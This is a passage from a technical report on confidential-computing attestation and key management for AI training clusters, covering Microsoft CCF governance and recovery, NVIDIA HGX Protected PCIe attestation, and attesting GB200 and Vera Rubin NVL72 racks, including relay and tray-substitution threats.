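3. The members retire Node 0. Five nodes remain, and the service can still survive two crashes.
4. They retire Node 1, the primary. Writes stop, typically for a few seconds, until the others elect a new one. With four nodes left, the service can survive one crash.
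5. They retire Node 2, leaving three nodes with the new code. The service can survive one crash, as it could at the start.
6. The operators shut down the old nodes, and the members remove the old measurement from the table.

The order matters because if the operators stopped two of the old nodes first, the last one could not form a majority to admit replacements.

The service accepts both versions from step 1 to step 6, so they have to work together. In the first two releases of CCF 6.0, if a version 5 node became primary after a version 6 node had held that role, the version 5 node's signatures could crash the newer nodes. Microsoft's migration guide warns that some services might need a full disaster recovery as a result. Version 6.0.2 fixed the bug.

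The table of measurements controls which nodes can join. Removing an old measurement does not expel nodes already running the matching code, so the members have to vote them out separately. A node's evidence dates from the day it joined, and according to Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations*, renewing a node's certificate changes only the certificate's validity period. The evidence can therefore be out of date while every formal record still lists the node as trusted.

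### Who counts as a majority

A set of scripts called the constitution defines the voting rules. By default, a proposal needs approval from more than half of the members, but a consortium can give some members a veto or let one member add and remove nodes alone. Members can vote to change the constitution if its current rules allow it.

CCF comes close to the gatekeeper that a developer renting a cluster would want. The developer, the cloud provider and an outside auditor could each hold a vote. If the developer also had a veto, the provider could not approve new code without the developer's consent. CCF records proposals and votes in plain text with the members' signatures, so an auditor can see who approved what without reading the private data.

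Voting limits what one member can do, but a majority can still approve code that leaks everything. The ledger would show the vote and the code's measurement, but members would have to work out for themselves what the code does. Apple's public log has a similar weakness, although CCF requires several parties to agree before the code receives any secrets.

### Changing the keys when a node leaves

A membership epoch is a period in which the set of admitted nodes and their shared keys stay fixed. When a node leaves, a new epoch should begin with new keys, because otherwise the former member could still decrypt data the group encrypts later.

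CCF does not automatically replace the ledger key when it removes a node. The key stays the same until the consortium members vote to replace it, which Microsoft suggests doing when nodes leave the service. Removal has to come first, because a node that is still in the service when the key changes will receive the new one.

According to Microsoft, after the vote the nodes share the new ledger key by encrypting it with each node's public key. CCF also encrypts the old ledger key with the new one and stores the result in the ledger, so anyone with the newest key can read the whole history. If a removed node kept its key and can get a copy of the ledger, it can read entries written while it was in the network or before it joined, but not later ones.

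The vote does not replace the service's private key. Howard and colleagues say that CCF creates this key when the service first starts and during disaster recovery. Keeping the same key is harmless if a node leaves because of a broken fan, since the key never left the node's protected memory. But if an intruder extracted the key, removing the node and changing the ledger key would not stop the intruder from impersonating the service to its users. The members would probably have to run the disaster recovery procedure to get a new key, even if every other node were healthy.

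### Recovering after most nodes fail

If a majority of the nodes fail together, the rest cannot admit replacements, because recording a vote requires a majority of nodes. Microsoft's *Disaster Recovery* describes how to start again from a saved copy of the ledger. The copies may differ in length, so the operators look for the longest. In Microsoft's example, one node recovers signed entries up to number 243 and another up to 203, and the operators continue with the first.

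The new service can immediately read the public entries, including the list of members. It has a new private key and a new certificate, and the operators must distribute the certificate to every user. Users can also tell from the change that the service may have lost some recent entries, even ones it had reported as final.

Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares* describes how members recover the private data. They first vote for a proposal that opens the new service and names both the old and new certificates. They then submit their shares of a second key, which CCF used to encrypt the ledger key. CCF splits this second key into $n$ shares, one for each member who takes part in recovery. Any $k$ shares can rebuild it, and fewer than $k$ reveal nothing about it.

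The threshold $k$ also limits how well the service can keep a secret from its own members. The ledger holds the encrypted key and all the encrypted shares, so any $k$ members with a copy could presumably rebuild the key on an unattested laptop. The threshold starts out equal to the number of founding members unless the operator chooses another value, and members can later vote to lower it to as little as one.

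The developer of a training cluster faces the same choice. If the cluster's keys exist only in the protected memory of its nodes, a power failure could make every encrypted checkpoint unreadable. Splitting a backup key among several parties avoids this, but the developer has to be sure that $k$ of them will not collude.

### Three other ways to admit members

Constellation, a Kubernetes cluster of confidential virtual machines from Edgeless Systems, admits nodes without a vote. Edgeless Systems' *Join Service* (2022) describes a program that runs on each machine managing the cluster. A new node connects to this program and presents its evidence. If the evidence passes, the service requests a key for the node's disk from a separate key service and sends it to the node, along with a token for joining Kubernetes. The process is the same when the cluster first starts and when it grows automatically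 under load. This is closer to what a training cluster needs, since nobody has to approve each spare node, but it gives the people who set the acceptance policy much more power than a single CCF member has.

Signal, the encrypted messaging service, uses a group of enclaves to let people recover account data with a short PIN. Short PINs are easy to guess, so the enclaves count wrong attempts and refuse more after a limit. A malicious host could try to reset the count by restarting an enclave from old data, so Signal replicates the count across several enclaves with Raft, the consensus algorithm that also inspired CCF's. The enclaves attest to one another before they share anything. Signal runs the whole group itself, and its users' apps contain the measurement of the enclave code they will accept, so new code needs an app update instead of a vote like CCF's.

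NVIDIA FLARE (NVFlare) is software for federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model while each keeps its own data. NVFlare's *Confidential Computing* describes how the participants check each other. At startup, each one turns its evidence into a token and sends it to a central server. Before a job begins, the server checks the tokens and passes them to the participants, each of which applies its own policy and may refuse to take part. A token can be old by the time the job starts. A newer version adds fresh tokens and repeats the checks at regular intervals, and the system shuts down if any attested site fails. Mutual checking suits a few hospitals that do not trust one another. Ten participants need 90 checks per round, but 2,000 nodes would need almost four million.

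### From a few nodes to thousands

Consensus groups are small. Microsoft's *Overview of Azure Managed Confidential Consortium Framework* describes services that run on three or more machines, and Howard and colleagues tested groups of up to a handful of nodes. Each pair of extra nodes lets the service survive one more crash, whereas synchronous training becomes less reliable as it grows because the job stops when any node is missing.

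Suppose that each node has a 0.1% chance of crashing on a given day, independently of the others. A five-node CCF service loses its majority if three or more crash, which has a probability of about one in 100 million. For a training job on 2,000 nodes, the chance of at least one crash is

$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 0.86$$

The CCF service might never need its recovery procedure, while the training job would have to replace a node on most days.

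It therefore makes more sense to run a small CCF service, with the training nodes as its clients, than to run CCF's consensus across the training nodes. The service would keep the membership list and release keys. The developer would have to write the program that checks the training nodes' evidence, since CCF's built-in procedure admits only nodes of its own service. The service should be able to record members quickly enough, since Howard and colleagues measured about 65,000 writes per second on five nodes, far more than a few thousand joins would need. If one node of a five-node service crashed, the list would remain available and training could continue.

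Several parts of CCF would carry over to this arrangement. Each training node could tie its public key to its evidence in the same way. The ledger would record which nodes belonged to the run at any moment and which code the members had approved. Consortium members could still vote on new code, because the code changes only occasionally, but they could not reasonably vote on every hot spare that enters during a run. The rules would therefore have to let software admit any machine that meets conditions the members had already approved.

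Changing keys when a node is removed would protect a training run less than it protects a bank's ledger, where later transactions are new information that a former member can't read without the new key. A model's weights change only slightly from one day to the next, so a node that copied them before its removal already has most of what the new key would protect, especially late in the run. New keys would still keep the node from reading later checkpoints and any training data it had not yet seen.

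CCF's consensus also assumes that admitted nodes may crash but will otherwise follow the protocol. Howard and colleagues considered protocols that tolerate nodes that violate the rules, but rejected them partly because such protocols need about two-thirds of the nodes to be available and following the rules. CCF relies on attestation to keep out nodes that would violate the protocol. An attacker who broke the protection on a single node would have the shared keys, and the voting rules would not help until someone noticed.

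Attestation evidence is simpler in CCF than in a training cluster, because each CCF node submits a report from one processor. A training node has many roots of trust, and the verifier has to combine all of their reports into one verdict before the node can appear on a membership list.

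## NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers: one verdict for GPUs and switches

An NVIDIA HGX server of the Hopper generation contains eight GPUs and four NVSwitch chips, which carry NVLink traffic between the GPUs. Each of the twelve chips signs its own report. NVIDIA supplies a tool that checks all twelve reports and gives one verdict. The tool does not cover the CPU, whose report comes from another manufacturer, so something else has to combine that report with the tool's verdict.

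### A single GPU, from fused key to ready state

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces how a single H100, a Hopper GPU, proves its identity. NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU during manufacturing and issues a certificate for it. At boot, the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware. It then derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from a fused secret and measurements of that firmware, and signs a certificate for this key with its identity key. As in DICE, different firmware gives a different attestation key. One check in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* is whether the firmware identity in the certificate matches the one in the report.

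The verifier needs five certificates to link the attestation key to NVIDIA's root. The GPU supplies two, and its driver supplies the other three, including the root. Because a compromised driver could supply a false root, the verifier replaces the driver's root with its own copy. It also checks the certificates' status with NVIDIA's revocation service.

The GPU then signs a report with 64 measurement records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. The verifier uses these versions to download the matching reference values from NVIDIA and checks their signatures. It then compares the measurements with the reference values and fails the GPU if any differ.

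By this point the GPU and the driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, have used SPDM to agree on a master secret. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. But according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's computing platform, can run only after attestation succeeds.

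The GPU starts accepting them when software in the virtual machine sets it to a ready state. Gu and colleagues describe setting this state as the user's choice once the checks have passed. The GPU enforces the wait, but it does not appear to check any verdict itself before the wait ends.

### Why Hopper's switches need attestation

In ordinary confidential mode, a Hopper GPU treats NVLink as untrusted. Data for another GPU would have to pass through an encryption engine at each end, which slows some workloads. NVIDIA's *Introduction* explains that Protected PCIe mode avoids this by trusting NVLink and sending the data over it unencrypted. PCIe traffic between the processor and the GPUs stays encrypted.

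The mode works only if all eight GPUs and all four switches belong to one confidential virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur limit it to air-cooled HGX servers with exactly this layout. Using a single virtual machine keeps other customers off the links, but every gradient sent between GPUs still passes through a switch in readable form. A switch with altered firmware could copy or change the gradients. NVIDIA therefore added the switches to attestation when it released the mode for the H100 and H200.

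Someone with physical access could also tap the links. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms this and calls the mode an explicit tradeoff between performance and security. The reply also says the attack would be difficult because equipment that can decode NVLink is probably hard to get, the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and the tap might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice. These obstacles would stop most technicians, but perhaps not the state adversaries that a frontier developer worries about.

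### The Protected PCIe procedure

NVIDIA's *Architecture* sets out the tool's procedure in 16 steps, which come down to these:

1. The tool counts the GPUs and switches.
2. It checks that each GPU, and then each switch, is configured for confidential computing.
3. It collects a signed report from every GPU.
4. A verifier appraises the GPU reports. The user chooses between a verifier on the same machine and NVIDIA's online service.
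5. If the GPUs pass, the tool collects reports from the switches, and the same kind of verifier appraises them.
6. If the switches pass, the tool checks the topology, meaning how the twelve chips are connected.
7. It sets the GPUs to the ready state and shows the user the result of each check.

After each appraisal, the software compares the verifier's findings with a policy written in Rego, a language for such rules. A GPU with a valid signature can still break the policy, for instance if its debugging functions are on. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* describes built-in policies that users cannot change, but NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* lists an option for supplying a policy file. A developer with stricter requirements should find out which applies to the installed version.

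In NVIDIA's published sample run, the tool finds eight GPUs and four switches. It uses one nonce for all the GPUs and a different one for all the switches. The nonces show that each group of reports is fresh, but only the topology check connects the GPUs to the switches.

### What the topology check can catch

NVIDIA says only that the topology check confirms the devices are "securely connected in the expected configuration." To do this, the check presumably has to compare the switches the GPUs are connected to with the switches whose reports just passed. It could also compare the GPUs the switches are connected to with the GPUs whose reports passed.

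Suppose an attacker has altered the firmware of one switch in server A and also controls server B, whose switches are untouched. When the tool requests a report from the altered switch, the attacker forwards the request to a switch in server B and returns that switch's report. The tool then has twelve genuine, fresh reports with approved measurements. A topology check should detect that server A's GPUs have no link to the switch that produced the report. Without that check, the tool would accept all twelve reports, and the altered switch would carry the training traffic in plain text.

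The security of this comparison depends largely on where the tool gets its information about the links. If each GPU includes its neighbors' identities in its signed report, the attacker cannot edit them afterward. But the GPU also needs a reliable way to identify its neighbors. If an altered switch could give the GPUs another switch's identity, the attack would pass the comparison undetected.

The check also cannot catch an attacker who replaces all twelve of server A's reports with server B's. Those reports are consistent with one another because they describe a correctly connected set of chips, but it is the wrong set. To rule out this relay attack on a whole server, someone has to know which chips should be in server A, as Google does from its inventory, or prove that the chips are connected to server A's processor.

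### Encrypted links on Blackwell

Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation, removes the need to trust the links. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes confidential computing with NVLink encryption across up to eight GPUs on the HGX B200 and HGX B300. The links have their own encryption hardware, so data does not need to pass through the engine that slowed Hopper down.

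The feature arrived some time after the hardware. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user set up a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, found that NVLink did not work, and learned that support would come in a later release. The thread ends with a report of B200 systems working with driver version 590. A product's specifications may therefore list a protection that the installed software cannot yet turn on.

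Encryption also changes which chips the customer has to trust, because a switch that carries only encrypted data can interrupt the traffic but cannot read it. Google Cloud's API seems to reflect this. For Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, it accepts reports from both GPUs and switches, while its newer format for multi-GPU secure passthrough has a list of GPU reports.

Encrypted links still slow training down. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* compares runs with the protections on and off, on a server with eight B200s and Intel processors. Training took 10 to 13% longer with them on, and the entire difference came from encrypted communication between GPUs, such as all-reduce. At that rate, a 30-day run would take roughly three to four days longer. This estimate is rough for a large cluster because the experiments used a single server, with no traffic between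 servers. They also did not test whether the system is secure.

On Hopper, NVIDIA allows either one GPU per confidential virtual machine or, with Protected PCIe, all eight GPUs in one. But for its Kubernetes-based design, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires every GPU on a host to be in confidential mode and assigned to the same virtual machine. That requirement should not be a problem for a training job that uses the whole server. In NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, however, many computers share one NVLink network.

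### Joining the processor's report to the GPUs'

Before releasing a key, a developer needs attestation results for the processor as well as the GPUs, because the key goes to the virtual machine that the processor protects. Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, can put both results in one signed document, which Intel (2026) calls composite attestation.

Intel's client software, running in the confidential virtual machine, collects a report from the processor and separate reports from up to eight GPUs. It sends them to Intel's service, which checks the processor's report and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA. NVIDIA returns a signed verdict. Intel's service verifies NVIDIA's certificate, puts the verdict and its own findings in a token, and signs the token.

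In Intel's sample token, a single true-or-false value sums up the GPU results. Below it, each GPU has an entry with its model, a unique device number, its driver and firmware versions, and the outcome of each check. A key server can therefore base its decision on these entries instead of the summary. Intel's documentation describes only processor and GPU evidence, so a Hopper server in Protected PCIe mode would probably need a separate check for its switches.

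The service depends on both Intel and NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's verifier is down, Intel issues no token, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. Intel can run a local copy of NVIDIA's verifier instead, but that copy still gets its reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA.

The token shows that a genuine confidential virtual machine and a set of genuine GPUs both passed, but it does not prove that they are in the same server. Intel describes the two sets of evidence as independent and allows the GPU to be in a remote server, provided that the GPU's driver runs there too. A shared nonce would not prove that they share a server either, because an attacker can forward the nonce to a GPU anywhere.

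The proof has to come from the software in the virtual machine. If the processor's report covers that software, the verifier can confirm that the virtual machine started an unmodified NVIDIA driver, which has an encrypted session with its GPUs, and a client that requests reports only from those GPUs. The developer can then rely on the processor's signature to verify the software, and on that software to get reports from the right GPUs.

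This chain can break in several ways. The policy might check the firmware that starts the virtual machine but ignore the driver and the client. The driver might not confirm that its encrypted session is with the same GPU that signed the report. If an attacker has stolen a key that can forge the processor's report, the claims about the software can't be trusted, so the attacker could combine them with genuine GPU reports from another server.

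As a partial remedy, the key server could keep a list of which GPUs belong in which server, check the device numbers in the token against it, and reject any combination that isn't listed. As with Google's policies, this works only if the list is accurate and nobody has moved the chips.

Gu and colleagues describe new designs from Intel and AMD that would let a GPU read and write a virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. A trusted component on the processor's side first uses SPDM to check the GPU's identity and measurements, then passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which decides whether to accept the GPU. Because the processor would help establish the connection, less would depend on ordinary software. Linux gained initial support for the device checks and link encryption in February 2026, with more planned for later versions. NVIDIA's version 590 driver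 still moved data through shared memory, with software encrypting it first.

### What outsiders could inspect

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University had little official documentation to work from. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls to closed components, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks. They then examined six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU.

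On one path, the driver sends management commands to a controller in the GPU. The commands were encrypted, but most of the information used to queue them was not. An attacker who controlled the host could see when the driver issued commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop them. On a second path, the time a transfer took revealed something about its size. A third path, used to erase GPU memory, relied on completion signals that the host could alter, because the engine that sends them can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed queue information.

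These weaknesses expose facts about the traffic, not the weights or training data. But the team was least able to inspect the path that carries the weights and data, because it runs through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software. They saw the software call standard encryption functions with the expected keys, which suggests that it protects the data. They could not confirm that it encrypts everything it should, though, and they listed the path's security as unknown.

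The GPU's control registers raised a similar problem. In confidential mode, a firewall hides most of them from the host. The team read all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in the register space, and 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 returned other values, and public documentation doesn't explain what all of them do. The team asked NVIDIA why these must stay visible.

Public sources differ on which engine inside the GPU produces the attestation report. An NVIDIA talk names one and the patents name another. Gu and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to security, since both engines are inside the part of the GPU that the customer has to trust anyway. Their argument is reasonable, but the disagreement between sources shows how much of that part outsiders know only by inference. Passing attestation proves that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA approved. Researchers can examine the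 software Apple approves, on which its customers rely, but most of NVIDIA's GPU firmware is closed.

The team's server had eight H100s, but its software did not yet support using them together in confidential mode, so the team ran its experiments on one GPU. It did not test Protected PCIe or its topology check.

### Who runs the tool

The customer runs NVIDIA's tool inside the confidential virtual machine, with the administrator rights it needs to set the ready state. This is convenient for a customer who controls the virtual machine and wants to avoid sending data to the wrong GPU, but it provides much less assurance for a remote key server.

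An intruder who replaces the tool can make it skip every check, set the GPUs to ready, and print a table showing that each stage succeeded. The ready state would look the same as if the checks had passed. A key server should therefore ignore the printed result and request evidence that it can verify itself.

For the GPUs and switches, it could require a verdict signed by NVIDIA's online service or appraise the original reports. It should also choose the nonce. The *Quick Start Guide* explains that the tool generates a nonce if the user does not provide one, and that it can read reports from saved files instead of live devices. Saved files let one machine check reports produced by another. But an untrusted tool could use the same option to present old reports, or another server's, and a nonce it chose itself would not reveal the substitution.

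The topology check is harder to hand over. In NVIDIA's procedure, the online service appraises the devices, but the tool checks the topology itself, even when the user chooses remote verification. NVIDIA's signature on the device verdicts therefore may not cover the connections between the devices. The key server would have to either repeat the check using the original reports or trust the copy of the tool in the virtual machine.

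Trusting that copy requires the processor's report to cover the tool as well as the driver. On AMD machines at Google Cloud, this would depend on Google's virtual TPM. A developer could reduce this dependence by building the tool and driver into a fixed disk image whose hash is part of the initial launch measurement.

The verdict can also go out of date. For servers running models that answer requests, NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, before the virtual machine receives its decryption keys. A training server that followed the same practice would still depend on its first-day verdict weeks later. If a technician replaces a failed GPU, the old verdict applies to a chip that is no longer there. The key server should then require new evidence from the whole server, because the new GPU has to pass its own check and also fit the topology with the other eleven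 chips.

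## NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks: many computers attested as one

In an eight-GPU server, one virtual machine can reach every GPU and every NVSwitch chip, so one program can collect all their reports. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack to a single NVLink network, but no operating system in the rack can reach all of them.

NVIDIA (2026) describes a reference compute tray with two processors and four GPUs, so the rack's 72 GPUs fill 18 compute trays. Each compute tray normally runs its own operating system, which makes it a node. The NVSwitch chips are in separate switch trays, each with a small processor that runs NVOS, NVIDIA's Linux-based operating system for these trays. Each switch tray is therefore also a computer, but it isn't part of any node.

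During training, a GPU sends gradients to GPUs in 17 other nodes through switches that none of those nodes controls. On early hardware for the successor rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's engineers measured an all-reduce between nodes at about 745 gigabytes per second over NVLink. Developers buy these racks for that speed, so they are unlikely to bypass the switches by using a slower network.

The shared network also makes it harder to exclude a node. With separate servers, an operator can withhold keys from a server that fails attestation and disconnect it. In a rack, the failed node's four GPUs stay connected to the same switches as the other 68. Either the switches must be configured to block the failed node from the others' memory and traffic, or the GPUs must encrypt what they send.

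### What a switch tray reports

NVIDIA's guide to attesting the GB200 switch system covers six sources of signed evidence in each tray:

| Source | What the evidence covers | Where a verifier can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Its firmware | Management controller or NVOS |
| FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits | The file that configures the circuits | Management controller or NVOS |
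| Host processor | The UEFI firmware that starts it | Management controller or NVOS |
| First NVSwitch chip | Its firmware | Management controller or NVOS |
| Second NVSwitch chip | Its firmware | Management controller or NVOS |
| TPM | The NVOS bootloaders and some UEFI settings | NVOS only |

Except for the TPM, each part reports over SPDM through its own root of trust. Each of these five parts keeps its firmware in two flash memories. The root of trust measures both memories and the two copies of its own firmware. An attacker who altered the spare copy, hoping the part would later start from it, would therefore change a measurement.

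The TPM covers less. NVIDIA lists the bootloaders and some UEFI settings as covered, but not the rest of NVOS. A verifier checking the programs running on the switch probably has to rely on the bootloader to reject an altered operating system.

Collecting the evidence from one tray takes these steps:

1. The verifier logs in to the management controller over a dedicated network port. It uses Redfish, DMTF's standard web interface for managing servers.
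2. The controller returns a list of the five parts that report over SPDM.
3. For each part, the verifier downloads the certificate chain, sends a nonce and requests all measurements.
4. The controller collects the signed measurements in the background. The verifier asks at intervals whether the task has finished, then downloads the result.
5. The verifier logs in to NVOS over a separate management network. It sends a nonce and a list of TPM registers, and downloads the TPM's signed report and certificate.

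NVOS can also supply the five SPDM reports, so a verifier could get everything from NVOS and skip the management controller. Querying both may catch more attacks. If an intruder controls one tray's NVOS and forwards requests to an uncompromised tray, the first tray's management controller would still return the certificates of its own tray's parts, which would not match those from NVOS.

The TPM report is available only through NVOS. An altered NVOS cannot forge the TPM's signature, but it can withhold the report or substitute one from another tray.

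A verifier should also supply its own nonce every time. The nonce is optional in SPDM report requests made through NVOS, and the tray's own management controller generates one if it is omitted.

Both routes require a login, and a cloud provider may not want to give customers logins to its switches. In that case, the provider would collect the reports and pass them to the customer. Like the courier in Google's design, the provider could not forge a passing report, but it could send a customer's nonces to any switch trays, including trays in another rack.

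### How many reports a rack produces

NVIDIA's guide does not give the number of switch trays in a rack. The usual GB200 NVL72 configuration has nine, each with two NVSwitch chips, for a total of 18 chips. With six sources per tray, the nine trays produce 54 pieces of evidence, not counting evidence from the GPUs.

For the compute trays, NVIDIA's reference design adds four ConnectX-7 network cards to the two processors and four GPUs. If every one of these parts signs one report, the count is:

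| Part | Per tray | Trays | Reports per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-tray parts reporting over SPDM | 5 | 9 | 45 |
| Switch-tray TPMs | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| GPUs | 4 | 18 | 72 |
| Processors | 2 | 18 | 36 |
| ConnectX-7 network cards | 4 | 18 | 72 |
| Total | | | 234 |

The true number is higher, because compute trays also contain management controllers and BlueField data processing units. Even so, 234 reports are enough to make small error rates matter. Suppose that each report has a 0.1% chance of failing for an innocent reason, such as a timeout. The chance that at least one fails is

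$$1 - 0.999^{234} \approx 0.21$$

About one in five healthy racks would then fail its first check. A verifier could retry the failed reports, but it would need a rule for how many retries to allow and whether the other 71 GPUs should wait.

### Confidential mode on GB200 and GB300 racks

The rack needs a confidential mode to keep gradients secret, because signed firmware reports do not do this. For most of the GB200's lifetime, NVIDIA's public documents did not list such a mode.

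The August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) cover a single Blackwell B200 GPU and the eight-GPU Hopper mode. NVIDIA later described encrypted NVLink for up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one HGX server. In the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user learned that the GB10, a small Grace Blackwell chip for desktops, has no confidential mode. When the user asked about the GB200, the reply said that the limit was specific to the GB10. That suggested the larger chips could support the mode, but the reply did not say that a rack could turn it on.

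On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA extended confidential computing to the Grace Blackwell NVL72 and introduced a new form of it called Confidential Bare Metal, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026) reports that Google Cloud will be among the first to offer the technology at rack scale, on bare-metal machines such as its A4X Max, which uses the GB300 NVL72. The GB300 is a later version of the GB200. Both generations of rack therefore have announced support, though it is recent.

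Support also depends on how the customer runs the machines. NVIDIA's design for confidential containers on Kubernetes lists the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 GPUs, all with AMD or Intel processors, but no NVL72 rack. NVIDIA's racks use its own Arm-based Grace and Vera processors, so the AMD and Intel protections for virtual machines are not available on them.

### What changes on bare metal

A bare-metal customer rents the whole server and installs the operating system, with no provider hypervisor underneath. NVIDIA recommends this arrangement for AI labs and model providers with dedicated hosts. The trust boundary excludes the infrastructure owner but includes the customer's own host software and administrators.

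That suits a developer who mainly worries about the cloud provider, but it protects much less against the developer's own insiders. An administrator with full control of a node's operating system could probably read any cluster key the node uses, and so could an intruder who stole that administrator's password. A developer worried about this would need further protection inside the operating system, such as the program-level checks in *ENCLAVEX*.

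On bare metal, the evidence also has to cover more software. The host's operating system handles the keys, so the verifier has to check how that system started, whereas it can ignore the host of a confidential virtual machine. Lambda, a cloud company, gives its bare-metal customers access to each server's TPM for this purpose.

The provider still has to run the management controllers, replace trays and configure the network. Lambda runs its BlueField network processors in a mode that blocks access from the customer's operating system. This prevents an intruder on the server from altering them, but leaves the provider in control of them.

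### Vera Rubin: announced and documented

NVIDIA announced rack-wide confidential computing at the CES trade show in January 2026 for the Vera Rubin NVL72, which combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera processors. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) lists confidential computing among the rack's features and gives a release date in the second half of 2026. VentureBeat wrote that the rack encrypts every bus across the GPUs, the processors and the NVLink network, and called it the first platform to do so at that scale.

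On its product page, NVIDIA calls the result a "unified security domain" that covers the GPUs, the processors and the links between them. NVIDIA says the platform is in full production, and Patrizio (2026) reported on October 1 in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* that CoreWeave had it in its cloud. Google Cloud planned to open Vera Rubin machines to European customers in November and eventually to have 960,000 Rubin GPUs, enough to fill more than 13,000 racks.

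The software was less settled. On November 2, 2026, NVIDIA's engineers described tests of Vera Rubin with driver version R615.23 and said that official support for the platform would come with version R620. Their published checks covered deployment, conformance and the speed of all-reduce. On early hardware, a Kubernetes component crashed repeatedly because a library did not recognize the Rubin architecture. A developer should ask which driver turns on the confidential mode and whether the cloud provider has installed that driver, although none of this shows that the mode does not work.

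The product pages promise encryption and attestation without explaining how the rack reaches one verdict. In an eight-GPU server, a single driver sets up the encrypted connections for all the GPUs. In a rack, 18 drivers on 18 nodes have to agree that their GPUs may exchange data, and the pages do not say who checks whom or which program distributes the NVLink keys. If every pair of GPUs had its own key, the rack would need

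$$\frac{72 \times 71}{2} = 2{,}556$$

keys. One shared key would be simpler, but a single compromised GPU could then expose the traffic of all the others.

NVIDIA does have a mechanism for several nodes. In June 2026, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) gave a talk on extending attestation from Hopper GPUs to the Vera Rubin rack. In their abstract, they mention a multi-node solution for confidential computing and the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and NVSwitch chips as one trusted system. They also list problems that NVIDIA and other companies still have to solve together: binding separate components into a trusted subsystem so that an attacker cannot relay or substitute them, inconsistent implementations, and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

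NVIDIA has a commercial interest in presenting its racks as secure, so its engineers' list of unsolved problems deserves more weight than the phrase on the product page.

### Tying the parts of a rack together

The relay attack on a switch in an eight-GPU server also works between racks. If an altered NVSwitch chip in rack A returns the report of a genuine chip in rack B, all 234 reports for rack A still pass verification.

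Substituting a tray does not require forwarding. A technician could replace a switch tray with another, perhaps one with added hardware that the firmware measurements do not cover. The new tray would sign its own reports, and they would pass. The verifier could detect the swap only if it had a record of which tray belonged in that slot.

An inventory like Google's would supply that knowledge. For one rack, it would list at least 234 identities and need updating whenever someone replaced a tray. As with Google's policies, a listed tray could still pass attestation as part of the rack after someone had moved it elsewhere.

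Another approach is a topology check like the one in NVIDIA's eight-GPU tool, which has at most 32 GPU-switch pairs to compare. If each of the rack's 72 GPUs connects to each of its 18 switch chips, there are 1,296 pairs, and the information about them comes from 18 nodes. A verifier can easily compare that many entries, but getting trustworthy information from all 18 nodes at the same moment is harder. If a node reboots or a tray is swapped during collection, the combined data could describe a configuration the rack never had.

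Nodes have some protection against relays because the key server can encrypt its reply with the public key in a node's evidence. A switch tray lacks this protection because it receives no secret. The verifier gets only the switch's report, and no later step requires the switch to hold the right private key.

That is a strong reason to encrypt the NVLink traffic between GPUs. If the encryption also authenticated each message, the GPUs would detect any changes a switch made. The verifier could then treat a doubtful report from a switch as a threat to the run's reliability instead of its secrecy.

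Nodes also need a way to recognize one another. In Jing, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Using Recursive Attestation to Scale Trust in Modern Heterogeneous Cloud Architectures*, researchers from Imperial College London and Intel propose one for clouds with mixed hardware. It works like this:

1. The customer attests a single program, the infrastructure agent, and checks its policy. The agent holds a private key for the whole cluster.
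2. The customer encrypts instructions for the software to run, using the matching public key, and gives them to the provider's scheduler, which cannot read them.
3. On each machine the scheduler picks, a small deployment agent sends its evidence to the infrastructure agent, which has a separate module for each vendor's type of evidence.
4. If the evidence passes, the infrastructure agent releases the cluster's private key to the deployment agent, which decrypts the instructions and checks the software before starting it.
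5. The deployment agent gives the key to a controller program that handles the machine's communication. Controllers with the key accept each other without further attestation.

If each of a rack's 18 nodes checked every other node, the rack would need 306 checks, but using one infrastructure agent reduces that to 18. The design also ignores differences that do not affect security, such as the amount of memory in a machine, so two nodes with the same job can have the same identity even if their boot measurements differ.

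Its weakness is the shared key, because anyone who extracts it from one machine can pose as a member of the cluster and decrypt the customers' instructions. Jing and colleagues exclude physical tampering from their threat model. Their prototype also simplifies the use of SPDM and the protection of device connections, which they expect other technology to supply. The scheme therefore connects nodes to one another, but a rack must also connect GPUs and switches to nodes.

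### Different interfaces and missing policies

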